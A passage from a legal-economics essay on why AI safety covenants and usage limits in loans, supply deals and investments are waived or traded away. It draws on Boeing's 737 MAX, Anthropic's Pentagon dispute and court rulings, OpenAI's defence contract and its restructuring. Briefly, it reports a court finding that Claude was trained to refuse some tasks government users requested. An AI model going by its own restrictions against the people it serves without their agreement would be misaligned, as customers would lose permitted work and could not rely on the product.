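Shavell's argument is much weaker for the largest developers. The D.C. Circuit noted in September 2026 that Anthropic's reported valuation had passed $900 billion, according to National Law Review. A 0.1% chance of losing a company worth that much is an expected loss of $900 million, more than twenty times the cost of the test. Even if the owners thought a catastrophe had only a 10% chance of wiping out the company, their expected loss would be $90 million. On these numbers, the developer should run the test without a covenant.

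High valuations make cheap tests safer from this kind of trade, but they do much less to protect costly delays that guard against the very largest disasters. Suppose that delaying a major model for several months costs $3 billion and lowers the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. The delay prevents $10 billion of expected harm. But the owners can lose no more than their $900 billion, so the delay is worth at most $900 million to them, and only $1 million to a bank with a $1 billion loan. The two parties would drop the delay because it costs more than it is worth to them.

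A valuation is also a poor guide to what victims could collect. It reflects the future profits investors expect, which a catastrophe could destroy long before a court ruled. A developer whose model had helped a terrorist would argue that the terrorist caused the harm. A rich company can put a risky activity into a subsidiary with few assets. Smaller developers remain close to Shavell's case of an injurer who can't pay for the harm.

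### At signing, at renewal and between competitors

A safety term is cheapest to remove before anyone signs. On a one-year loan of $1 billion, the bank in the example would give up the testing covenant for an extra 0.1 percentage points of interest, and the developer would pay up to 4 percentage points to be rid of it. Dropping the covenant at this stage involves no breach or waiver, and anyone who later reads the agreement will find an ordinary loan at a slightly higher rate.

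When the loan expires, the developer can also ask for a new one without the covenant. An outsider may then have no right under the new agreement, even if their right under the old one was irrevocable.

Competition speeds this up. A bank that insists on the covenant has to offer terms $40 million better than a bank that leaves it out, which gives up only $1 million of protection. One careful lender can't do much about that unless credit is scarce. When the safety terms are limits on how customers use a model, developers are the ones competing, and a customer who dislikes one developer's limits can look for another with fewer. A developer with a much better model can keep its limits for longer.

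Boeing's sale of the 737 MAX to Southwest Airlines shows how a term agreed at signing can work against safety. Southwest flew only 737s and wanted its pilots to move to the new version without expensive simulator training. The US House transportation committee disclosed in its 2020 report on the aircraft's design and certification that Boeing had agreed in 2011 to a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required such training. Southwest's first order was for 150 aircraft, so Boeing stood to lose at least $150 million if the regulator required the training.

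The MAX had new software called MCAS that could push the nose down without a pilot's command. House investigators found that Boeing staff had downplayed MCAS, partly because they worried that presenting it as a new function would lead to more training. The Federal Aviation Administration didn't require simulator training, and most pilots didn't know MCAS existed. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people, who had no say in Boeing's contract with Southwest.

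The discount would only have moved money from Boeing to Southwest, so it didn't change the two companies' joint gain from avoiding the training. But it raised Boeing's own cost of accepting the training, and Boeing was the company that dealt with the regulator. The contract therefore put pressure on Boeing to avoid the training without removing any safety duty. An AI customer would put similar pressure on a developer by negotiating a rebate for every month a safety test delayed a model.

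The case can't show that the discount caused the crashes. Other airlines also wanted to avoid simulator training, and Boeing was racing to catch up with a new Airbus. Simulator sessions also might not have covered an MCAS failure.

### The two limits Anthropic kept

A customer whose actions are limited by a safety term has a reason to want it removed, and can offer money or access in exchange. In 2025 and 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to make this trade, and the resulting lawsuits made an unusual amount of the negotiation public.

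The facts come mainly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's policy for military users already permitted uses such as offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

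That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new Pentagon platform. Officials told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow the department and its contractors to use Claude "for all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of them in exchange for access, but refused to drop the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the lawmakers who wrote existing laws hadn't anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible, and that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably.

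In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into all of the department's contracts for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said that none of the department's many other vendors had ever raised them. He said that if Anthropic didn't accept the wording by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the department, its partners or any other agency. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits.

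Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the military up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. He formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March. The following day the department's negotiator, Emil Michael, sent Amodei a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

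In an ordinary negotiation, a company that turns down an offer loses only the deal, but Anthropic stood to lose much more than the $200 million agreement. It told the court that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars" if they stood. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about being associated with it. By September it was claiming that the designation had already cost it billions in business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

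The waiver formula predicts that Anthropic would have sold the two limits. Here, G is the Pentagon's cost of complying with them, and Anthropic would bear almost none of the harm if the government misused Claude to watch Americans. A company that cared only about its own losses would have given up the limits for much less than $200 million, but Anthropic kept them and risked losing billions.

Anthropic's leaders may have cared about the people the limits protect, or they may have expected that keeping the limits would help the company with staff and customers. The rise in its valuation after the exclusion fits the second explanation, but its business was growing quickly anyway. The case shows that a developer will sometimes refuse to trade away safety terms even when refusing is very expensive. It doesn't show how Anthropic would have responded to a quiet request from a less threatening customer,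 or whether it would have enforced the limits after a breach it could hardly have detected.

### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had used two different laws to exclude Anthropic, so the company challenged them in two courts.

In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled mostly for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them publicly, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law in that case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and Lin held that Anthropic didn't fit the definition. She also found that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with the company.

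Lin didn't require the Pentagon to accept the two limits. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier, as a second National Law Review article on her ruling emphasises. Her decision protects a company from some kinds of punishment for refusing to trade away safety terms, but it doesn't protect the terms themselves or give the people who might come under surveillance a right to enforce them.

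The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September, two to one. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, the law at issue, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that the law didn't require a bad motive. According to *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026), the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions," but the legal question was what the company did.

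According to Katsas, Anthropic trained restrictions into Claude that had stopped it from performing some tasks government users requested. "Because Anthropic was willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training," he wrote in a passage quoted by MeriTalk, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system might fail when needed. He rejected the free speech claim because he thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views.

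This is consistent with Lin's finding that Anthropic couldn't enforce the limits technologically, because the two courts were looking at different stages. Anthropic can't access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, but it decides how to train the next version. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the government had dropped its claim about interference after installation, and that Anthropic had resolved the refusals the court cited.

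Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress wrote the law to deal with sabotage and deception, not with an American company that openly restricts its own product. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

Under the majority's reasoning, a developer's ability to build limits into its model can now justify excluding the company from defence work. Yet those limits protect outsiders better than purely contractual ones, which do little because the developer can't see a breach. National Law Review's article on the appeal suggests that even ordinary features of commercial software, such as the ability to cut off a customer who doesn't pay, could fall within the ruling.

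On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Anthropic argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to grant it, because the full court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' defence work, while Lin's ruling against the broader measures stands.

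### Who should decide what the military may do

The best argument for the Pentagon is that the elected president and Congress should decide what the armed forces may lawfully do, rather than an unelected company such as Anthropic. If every supplier could add its own prohibitions, a commander might have to check a dozen private policies before acting, and some of those policies might reflect views that voters had rejected.

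Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a practical version of this argument for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical AI keeps control over lawful military uses. Michael gave an example in a court declaration, saying that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. That would be a serious drawback in a war, if Anthropic did insist on it. Lin found no evidence that the company had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policies.

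Anthropic agreed that the military makes military decisions, but argued that it shouldn't have to sell its product for a use in which it believed the product was unsafe, and that the Pentagon could buy from someone else. This answers most of the democratic argument, because a government's authority to decide what is lawful doesn't entitle it to every company's services. The answer is weaker if one supplier's model is so much better than the others that the military needs it.

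Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, WFMD reports. If so, prohibiting those uses would have restricted the department little in practice, and the dispute was mostly about who had the final say. But "all lawful uses" also covers whatever a later government makes lawful, and the two sides disagreed about how well current law restrains AI surveillance.

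Neither side represented everyone at risk. Americans can vote against a government that spies on them, though they may not find out about the spying. People in other countries whom an autonomous weapon might kill by mistake can't vote in American elections and have no contract with Anthropic.

### The terms OpenAI accepted

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Trump and Hegseth announced Anthropic's exclusion. It published extracts the next day in *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which listed three prohibited uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

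The contract allows the Pentagon to use OpenAI's system "for all lawful purposes," a permission Anthropic had refused to give without its two exceptions. The restrictions in the original extracts mostly follow existing rules. For example, the system may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon writes its own policy, so it might be able to relax this limit without OpenAI's agreement. OpenAI says that the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules as they stand today, and that later changes to those rules won't loosen the contract's restrictions. The published wording supports this best for one weapons directive, which it cites by date, and is less clear about the other rules.

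After public criticism, the two sides added language on 2 March stating that the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals," including through personal data bought from commercial suppliers. This closes a gap, because government agencies can buy location records and similar data that they might otherwise need a warrant to collect. OpenAI also reported an assurance that Pentagon intelligence agencies such as the NSA wouldn't use its services without a new agreement. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave room for argument about surveillance that officials describe as incidental.

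OpenAI claims that its limits are easier to enforce than Anthropic's were. The Pentagon reaches the models only through the cloud, where OpenAI runs its own safety filters and can check whether anyone violates the limits. OpenAI staff with security clearance also work with the users. These arrangements give OpenAI a real advantage over a company that can't see how the customer uses its product. According to a press article in the court record, Amodei called the reported safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo, written just after OpenAI had taken the business that Anthropic lost.

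OpenAI's remedy for a breach is weaker than its monitoring. When asked what would happen if the government broke the terms, OpenAI said it could terminate the contract, as with any other, but didn't expect to need to. If it did, it would lose access to a major customer that had just excluded another supplier over usage limits. The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could add to this danger, because a company that filters the Pentagon's requests can plainly affect how the product works.

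The amendment shows that publicity can make the parties to a contract add protection for outsiders within days. The parties here added it because OpenAI had published the wording and critics could see what was missing. But the same parties can remove the new language, and nothing in the extracts gives an outsider the right to object. The extracts also don't show what the rest of the contract permits or how the Pentagon has used the system since.

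Anthropic's refusal kept its own models out of uses it thought dangerous, but the Pentagon could still buy from other developers, so the public's protection depended on the weakest terms that any capable supplier would accept. OpenAI said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every developer, which would at least have stopped suppliers from competing by accepting weaker safety terms.

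### Investors who made money depend on a restructuring

Investors can also put a price on a company's internal safeguards. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and from 2019 the nonprofit's board controlled a subsidiary that could take investors' money but capped their profits. Anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The cap was meant to keep profit from overriding OpenAI's mission of developing AI for everyone's benefit, and it reduced what investors could gain from taking large risks. It wasn't a safety term in a contract with a lender or customer.

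In October 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion. Press reports at the time said the investors could ask for their money back if the company didn't convert to a for-profit structure within two years. In its next round, announced in March 2025, OpenAI was to receive up to $40 billion, mostly from the Japanese company SoftBank. SoftBank said the total could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI didn't restructure by the end of the year.

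A condition like this makes a safeguard expensive to keep. With $20 billion at stake, a company and its investors, if they considered just their own losses, would keep the old structure only if it spared them more than $20 billion in expected harm. The public, which the nonprofit existed to benefit, was not a party to the negotiation.

The investors got most of what they had bargained for. In December 2024, OpenAI proposed that the nonprofit give up control of the business, but it dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The restructuring OpenAI completed in October 2025 removed the profit cap but left the nonprofit with the power to appoint the company's directors, and SoftBank went ahead with its full investment.

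The reported conditions show that investors will make billions of dollars conditional on removing a control that limits their returns. They don't show that the investors wanted less safety, since a conventional company is also easier to value and to list on a stock exchange. They also don't show that OpenAI would have kept the cap without them, because its leaders wanted the change to raise more money. SoftBank could withhold money that OpenAI hadn't yet received. The 2024 investors could instead ask for their $6.6 billion back, which gave them leverage because OpenAI would probably have spent it by then.

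## Hold-up after money and work are committed

Economists call it hold-up when one party to a contract uses the other's sunk investment to extract better terms. OpenAI's investors could have done this by threatening to ask for their money back. *The holdup game* (2020) credits the modern use of the term to Victor Goldberg, who pointed out in 1976 that a company can choose among suppliers before it builds a plant but has much less choice afterwards.

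A safety term can give a counterparty this kind of leverage. The bank in the running example could threaten to enforce its testing covenant when a delay would harm the developer most, then demand payment to drop the matter. But a bank can lend a developer so much that enforcing the covenant would mainly hurt the bank.

### The printing press and the newspaper

Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, illustrate hold-up with the example of a printing press. The owner installs the press for a newspaper publisher at a rent of $5,500 a day. Running the press costs $1,500 a day and paying for it costs another $4,000, so the owner breaks even. Once the press is in place, the best offer from any other publisher is $3,500. The first publisher can plead hard times and push the rent down to almost $3,500, because the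 owner would do no better by switching customers. Klein and colleagues call the $2,000 difference between the two rents an appropriable quasi-rent. Without a second publisher, the owner could only move the press elsewhere for the equivalent of $1,000 a day, and the first publisher could take $3,000.

The owner can also threaten the publisher. A daily newspaper needs its press every night, so the owner can invent breakdowns and ask for more than $5,500. Even a clear contract doesn't fully protect the publisher, because the press might stand idle while the case is in court.

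The fear of hold-up does harm even if nobody carries out a threat. The publisher may pay for a standby press it wouldn't otherwise need, and the owner may refuse to install equipment that suits only one customer. An AI developer that feared hold-up by its bank might arrange a second lender or refuse to sign a strong safety covenant.

Oliver Williamson, who later won a Nobel prize for work on such problems, attributed hold-ups to opportunism, which he defined as "self-interest seeking with guile." Benjamin Klein came to think guile explained too little. In a 1996 article that Bolton (2019) reprints in part in *Covenant of Good Faith & The Economics of Contracts*, Klein argued that well-advised companies knowingly sign incomplete contracts because complete ones would cost too much to write, and that hold-ups occur when conditions change more than the companies expected.

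Klein's main example is a contract from 1919. Fisher Body needed specialised machines to make car bodies for General Motors, which promised to buy all its closed metal bodies from Fisher for ten years. The price was Fisher's variable cost plus 17.6%. Demand then rose sharply. On Klein's account, Fisher chose labour-intensive methods and distant plants because it earned 17.6% on every extra dollar of wages and transport, and this continued until General Motors paid off the Fisher brothers and bought the company. Other economists, including Ronald Coase, have disputed whether Fisher did this. Even so, it is plausible that one party can hold up another by insisting on the exact wording of a clause that no longer serves its purpose.

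A bank could do the same with a safety covenant that requires a test by Laboratory X. If the laboratory has closed, the bank could insist on the test, which nobody can run, and then collect a fee for waiving a clause that no longer protects anyone.

### Why safety terms leave so much to bargain over

Parties often can't describe future events precisely enough for a court to check later which one occurred, as Hart and Moore (1988) explain in *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation*. This problem is unusually severe for AI safety terms, because the parties must write them before they know what the next model can do.

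A bank's loan agreement might require a developer to have "adequate safeguards" before it releases a model that gives "significant help" with biological weapons. At signing, both sides may have in mind a chatbot with a filter that blocks dangerous questions. Two years later, the developer may have a model that can plan experiments and order materials. It is then unclear whether the model's help is significant if an expert could have managed without it, whether tests from the time of signing measure the new ability, and whether a filter on answers is an adequate safeguard for a system that acts. The bank and the developer can each defend the reading that suits them, much as OpenAI and its critics disagreed about which safeguards GPT-5.3-Codex required.

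The parties could make the wording more precise by naming a test and a passing score, but the test may stop being informative. Anthropic found that its quick tests of biological knowledge were no longer enough to determine whether a model was dangerous. A lender with a covenant tied to those tests could have enforced it exactly as written and still learned little about the risk.

Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, argue that the owner of an asset decides what happens in situations the contract doesn't cover. They call the rights spelled out in the contract specific rights, and the owner's rights over everything else residual rights. If a publisher orders a fixed number of books and then wants more, the owner of the press can refuse or name a price. An AI developer likewise holds the residual rights over its model. If the covenant covers biological weapons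 and the new model turns out to be good at attacking power grids, the developer may release it without testing that ability. A bank that wants such a test would have to bargain for it.

Grossman and Hart assume that the two sides can renegotiate at no cost once the facts become clear, so the two sides always reach the outcome that is best for them jointly, whoever owned what at the start. Ownership affects how they split the gains and how much each was willing to invest beforehand. Under the same assumption, a stronger right to enforce a safety term lets the bank charge more for a waiver, but the bank and the developer will still skip the test if that is best for them jointly.

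The parties may not want to close the gaps. Klein (2009), in *Asset specificity and holdups*, observes that each side negotiates both for terms that protect it from hold-up and for terms it can exploit later. A bank might prefer a phrase such as "adequate safeguards" because it gives the bank more chances to allege a breach and sell a waiver. The developer might accept the phrase because it expects to be the one interpreting it.

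### The price of a release

Now suppose the bank can refuse to pay the next instalment of its loan until Laboratory X has tested the new model, and that refusing costs the bank almost nothing. That low cost makes the bank's threat believable, unlike a threat to spend $5 million on a lawsuit to protect a $1 million stake. The developer hasn't released the model yet, so it can still comply, at a cost of $40 million.

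The price of a release again lies between the bank's $1 million stake and the developer's $40 million saving, and outsiders receive none of it. If the bank and the developer split the gain equally, the developer pays $20.5 million and each ends up $19.5 million better off than if the test had gone ahead.

The cost of the test largely determines whether the threat leads to a test or a payment. The figures below use the same expected harm of $100 million and assume that the developer bears none of it and the two sides split any gain equally.

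| Cost of the test | What the developer does | Payment to the bank | Outsiders' expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5 million | Runs the test | None | None |
| $5 million | Buys a release | $3 million | $99 million |
| $40 million | Buys a release | $20.5 million | $99 million |
| $150 million | Buys a release | $75.5 million | $99 million |

Society as a whole benefits from dropping the $150 million test, because it costs more than the harm it prevents. The $5 million test is a serious loss to society if dropped, and the bank earns $3 million for allowing the developer to drop it.

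A threat can still lead to an expensive test if the bargaining fails. The bank may need nineteen other lenders to approve a waiver, or it may fear that a paid waiver would become public. The two sides may argue over the price of the waiver for so long that running the test would be quicker. These obstacles benefit outsiders because they make the test more likely, though the parties would regard them as a nuisance.

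The price range changes if the developer has already released the model, because no later test can satisfy a duty to test before release. The bank can demand early repayment, and to avoid that the developer will pay at most what early repayment would cost it. That may be a few million dollars in fees for a developer with plenty of cash, but $300 million in higher interest and lost time for one that has spent the $1 billion on a half-built data centre. If the bank gains nothing from early repayment, splitting the $300 million equally gives it $150 million, far more than the test would have cost.

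If the developer thinks the bank is more than about 27% likely to find out that it secretly skipped the test, it would rather spend $40 million on the test than risk paying $150 million. But it can spend even less by going to the bank before the release and paying $20.5 million for a waiver. A strong remedy can therefore make the developer more honest with its bank without making the model any safer.

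Courts restrain hold-up to protect the party under pressure. In *Alaska Packers' Association v. Domenico* (1902), fishermen who had sailed to a remote Alaskan cannery refused to work without higher pay, and the company's superintendent agreed to pay it because he couldn't replace them in time. The court refused to enforce the new promise because the men had offered only the work they already owed. *The Demand for Immutable Contracts* (Davis, 2006) lists other doctrines courts use for the same purpose, including economic duress and the duty of good faith.

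A bank that charges for waiving a genuine breach probably has little to fear from these doctrines, because it is giving up a right it has. Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar want courts to ask instead whether the threat was credible. Under that approach, a developer might not have to pay a bank that was bluffing about a $5 million lawsuit, but would have to pay one that was ready to withhold an instalment. The developer wouldn't have to run the test in either case.

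### When enforcement hurts the enforcer

The bank's position is much weaker once it can't easily get its money out. Suppose it has lent the full $1 billion without collateral and would recover 40% in a default. The developer warns that the test will delay its release by three months, which may cause it to miss a payment. If the delay raises the chance of default by one percentage point, insisting on the test costs the bank $6 million in expected losses. That raises c in the enforcement formula from $5 million to $11 million, while the bank's gain from the test is still $1 million.

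The bank would now prefer to drop the test even if enforcing the covenant had no legal costs. The developer can get out of the covenant without giving anything in return by pointing to its fragile finances, much as the publisher did with the owner of the press.

Suppliers can depend on a developer too. Microsoft told investors in January 2026 that OpenAI accounted for about 45% of its $625 billion in contracted future commercial revenue, or roughly $280 billion. Amazon supplies Anthropic and is one of its largest shareholders. A 0.01% fall in Anthropic's share price would cost a shareholder of that size roughly $10 million, as much as the safety test was worth to it, and a public dispute over a skipped test could easily move the price by more.

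Contract totals overstate how much suppliers depend on a customer. A supplier's exposure is the gap between what its current customer pays and what the next one would pay. If Anthropic paid Amazon $11 billion a year for capacity that another company would rent for $9 billion, Amazon would have $2 billion a year at stake. While computing power is scarce, a supplier may be able to replace even a very large customer quickly. It would be more exposed in a glut, or if it had designed its data centres around one developer's needs.

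Business customers become dependent on a model when they reorganise their work around it. An insurance company that has rebuilt its claims department around one model might need a year and $50 million to switch. If it terminated the contract because the supplier skipped a bioweapons test, it would spend that time and money over a breach that had done it almost no harm. Before the reorganisation, it could have chosen another supplier for little more than the cost of negotiating a new contract.

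A lender can keep some leverage by paying in instalments, since the developer still wants the money it hasn't received. But instalments also expose the developer to hold-up, so it may prefer a lender that pays everything at once.

### Promising never to renegotiate

If the bank and the developer promised at the start never to change the covenant, the promise would be hard to make believable. Dewatripont (1988), in *Commitment Through Renegotiation-Proof Contracts with Third Parties*, considers a company that signs a contract with its workers to keep a rival out of its market. The contract might require the company to keep production high if the rival enters, which would push prices down. But once the rival has entered, the company and its workers would both gain by cutting production and sharing the savings. The rival can foresee this, so the contract doesn't deter it.

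A safety covenant is meant to reassure the public, but the public can rely on it only if the bank and the developer will still want to keep it when the test is due.

Dewatripont's result depends on both sides knowing the same facts. If one side has private information, some commitments can survive. For example, the developer may know that its model is likely to fail the test, and the bank may take a request for a waiver as a bad sign. If the request makes the bank think the test would prevent ten times as much harm, the bank's stake rises from $1 million to $10 million. That narrows the range of prices both sides would accept, but the developer would still pay up to $40 million, so they would probably still agree to drop the test.

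*Commitment without Reputation* also studies renegotiable contracts under private information. It finds that if others can observe the contract, the party that moves second can secure the best outcome any renegotiation-proof strategy allows. Most loan agreements are confidential, so the public usually couldn't observe the commitment.

The parties themselves may sometimes want a contract they can't change. Jolls (1997), in *Contracts as Bilateral Commitments*, argues that both can be better off if they are held to the original terms, even when both later want to modify them. In Davis's example, a retailer hires a software company to build a website. The retailer can't judge how hard the company works, so it offers a bonus based on the number of visitors. After the company finishes the site but before the visitors arrive, both sides would gain by replacing the bonus with a fixed sum, because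 the company dislikes risk and can no longer affect the result. If the company expects this from the start, the bonus gives it no reason to work hard.

An AI developer might want a testing duty it couldn't later change if that helped it win cautious customers or recruit staff. Without such a benefit, it has little reason to give up its freedom to change the duty.

The law also makes it hard for the parties to bind themselves to keep a safety term. According to a comment to section 311 of the Restatement, they can't give up their power to vary their duties to each other, although they can make an outsider's right irrevocable. They can therefore delete a clause that forbids amendments along with the safety term it protects. Davis found no reported English or American case in which anyone asked a court to enforce such a clause in a two-party contract. Later, in 2018, the UK Supreme Court held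 that parties can bind themselves to make changes only in writing, but a bank and a developer that wanted to drop a test would put the change in writing anyway.

Giving one outsider a veto is not enough either. Davis notes that a single outsider has an incentive to release the parties in return for a share of the gain. In the base example, the bank, the developer and the outsider could each gain $13 million by dropping the test. Davis's solution is a trust with many beneficiaries.

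Davis doubts that many companies want unchangeable contracts, since he found no sign of anyone using his apparently lawful method of creating them. A party that asks for such a contract may reveal that it has few alternatives. The parties can also disguise a change as a separate deal. A developer might pay its bank for a waiver through an inflated fee on its next bond issue. But Davis is describing only what the contracting parties want. The public, which would gain most from an unchangeable safety term, has no say in writing the contract.

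### When a safety term turns out to be wrong

Sometimes the public would be better off if the parties changed the term. Suppose the covenant bars the release of any new model until Laboratory X has tested it, which takes two months. The developer discovers that its current model gives dangerous help with biological weapons, and the developer has a corrected version ready. If the old model causes $80 million of expected harm a month, waiting for the test exposes outsiders to $160 million of expected harm, more than the $100 million the test is worth. Withdrawing the old model would be safer still, but the covenant doesn't require that. If the developer won't withdraw it, the bank should waive the test, which an unchangeable covenant would prevent.

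The parties could write an exception for emergencies, but Davis points out how hard it is to separate good changes from bad ones in advance. The retailer and the software company might want to adjust the bonus after an "unusually severe" downturn but be unable to define one. A safety covenant would likewise have to define an urgent correction in a way that a developer couldn't stretch to cover an ordinary profitable release.

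Commercial parties can keep contracts flexible without inviting hold-up. Choi and Triantis (2026), in *Designing Contract Modification*, explain why long-term contracts often set damages below the promisee's full loss and require good faith in any modification. Low damages make the contract easier to adjust, and the duty of good faith protects the money each side has invested in reliance on it. This combination does little to protect outsiders, because a bank and a developer can drop a valuable safety test while treating each other fairly.

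Letting outsiders challenge amendments would protect them more, but it might make contracts worse. Moszoro and Spiller (2018), in *Implications of Third Parties for Contract Design*, argue that officials who fear challenges from political opponents or losing bidders write more rigid contracts, so that fewer challenges succeed. Contractors charge more for the lost flexibility, which raises the cost to taxpayers. Studies they cite found that public contracts were longer than private ones and had more rule-based clauses, especially where politics was competitive. They concede that a contract under public scrutiny often has no private equivalent to compare it with. Still, the incentive could easily carry over to AI. If campaigners could contest every amendment to a loan, the developer and its bank might agree on a fixed checklist of tests because it was easy to defend in court, even if it would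 be out of date within a year.

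## How continuing relationships replace and discourage enforcement

Many businesspeople set the contract aside and overlook breaches because they want to keep doing business together, whereas companies in economists' accounts of hold-up press their contractual rights for whatever the other side will pay. An AI developer may keep a promise to its bank so that it can get another loan. But the bank may forgive a broken promise because it wants to keep lending to the developer, even if the promise was there to protect the public.

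### What manufacturers told Stewart Macaulay

For *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, Macaulay (1963) interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms to learn how carefully companies planned their deals and how often they used the law to settle disputes. All but two of the companies had plants in Wisconsin.

Larger companies often wrote detailed contracts for important deals, but when something went wrong, the two sides frequently settled it as if the contract didn't exist. One purchasing agent said he would phone the other side and sort the problem out, because quoting "legalistic contract clauses" would put future business at risk.

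Cancelled orders were a common example. A buyer who cancels an order legally owes the seller's expenses so far and lost profit. All ten purchasing agents Macaulay asked expected to pay only for major expenses, such as scrapped steel. All 17 salespeople he asked said they often had to accept cancellations. One lawyer's clients objected when he called a cancellation a breach of contract, because they didn't think they had done anything wrong.

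Lawsuits over contracts were rare. None of the 12 purchasing agents and 10 sales managers Macaulay asked had been involved in a contract dispute that went through a trial. Private contract cases made up less than 5% of the civil cases filed in federal trial courts in the 1961 fiscal year.

Companies had ways besides lawsuits to hold each other to their commitments. A supplier that delivered bad goods lost repeat orders, and other buyers heard about it. Salesmen and purchasing agents had often known each other for years, and some companies owned shares in their important customers, as Amazon does in Anthropic. Suing took up executives' time and often ended the relationship, which Macaulay compared to a divorce.

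Whether a company insisted on its rights also depended on which department decided. Sales departments disliked contracts because enforcing them upset customers, while finance departments liked them because they limited risk. A bank may be divided in the same way, since the manager who handles the developer's account has more to lose from a dispute with the developer than the bank's lawyers do.

Macaulay called his findings preliminary and warned that his choice of companies might have biased them. Matthew Braham criticised the study in 2000 for lacking a proper sample and statistics. In a reply quoted in *Stone Soup Mini-Course*, Macaulay said that Braham had misunderstood the argument and that other researchers had found similar behaviour in very different places.

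One case in the study involved harm to outsiders, though that wasn't the study's subject. Suppliers' employees who were injured while working on a utility's property had sued the utility so often that it had a lawyer plan its purchases carefully. The lawsuits made the utility take its contracts seriously, but mainly as a way to make its suppliers bear the cost of these claims.

Companies were more willing to sue once a relationship was over. Car dealers sued manufacturers that had cancelled their franchises, because they had no future business left to protect. A bank might likewise enforce a testing covenant only after it had decided to stop lending to the developer, by which time the untested model might already be on sale.

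### When a promise holds without a court

From the 1970s, the legal scholar Ian Macneil developed a general theory of such relationships. He placed contracts on a spectrum from discrete transactions, such as buying petrol at a station the driver will never visit again, to long relationships such as employment, in which nobody can write down every duty in advance. People in these long relationships rely on shared expectations about flexibility, loyalty and keeping the relationship going. Macneil thought almost every contract had some of these features.

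Economists use the term relational contract more narrowly. *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001) defines relational contracts as informal agreements "sustained by the value of future relationships." A party that is tempted to break its word will still keep it if the future business it would lose is worth more than what it would gain by breaking it.

Let δ be the value a company places today on receiving a dollar next year. If a relationship is worth V a year, starting next year, its whole future is worth δV + δ²V + δ³V and so on, which adds up to δ/(1−δ) times V. The company keeps its promise if

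one-time gain from breaking it ≤ δ/(1−δ) × V.

Suppose an AI developer has promised its bank to test a new model but knows the bank won't sue if it doesn't. Skipping the test would save the developer $40 million. The relationship is worth $10 million a year to the developer because no other bank would lend to it so cheaply. If the discount factor δ is 0.9, then δ/(1−δ) is 9 and the future of the relationship is worth $90 million. That exceeds the $40 million saving, so the developer runs the test, provided it is sure the bank would otherwise end the relationship.

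The promise would still hold if the relationship were worth only $4.5 million a year. The promise would fail if the developer were so short of money that its δ fell to 0.7, because the future relationship would then be worth only about $23 million.

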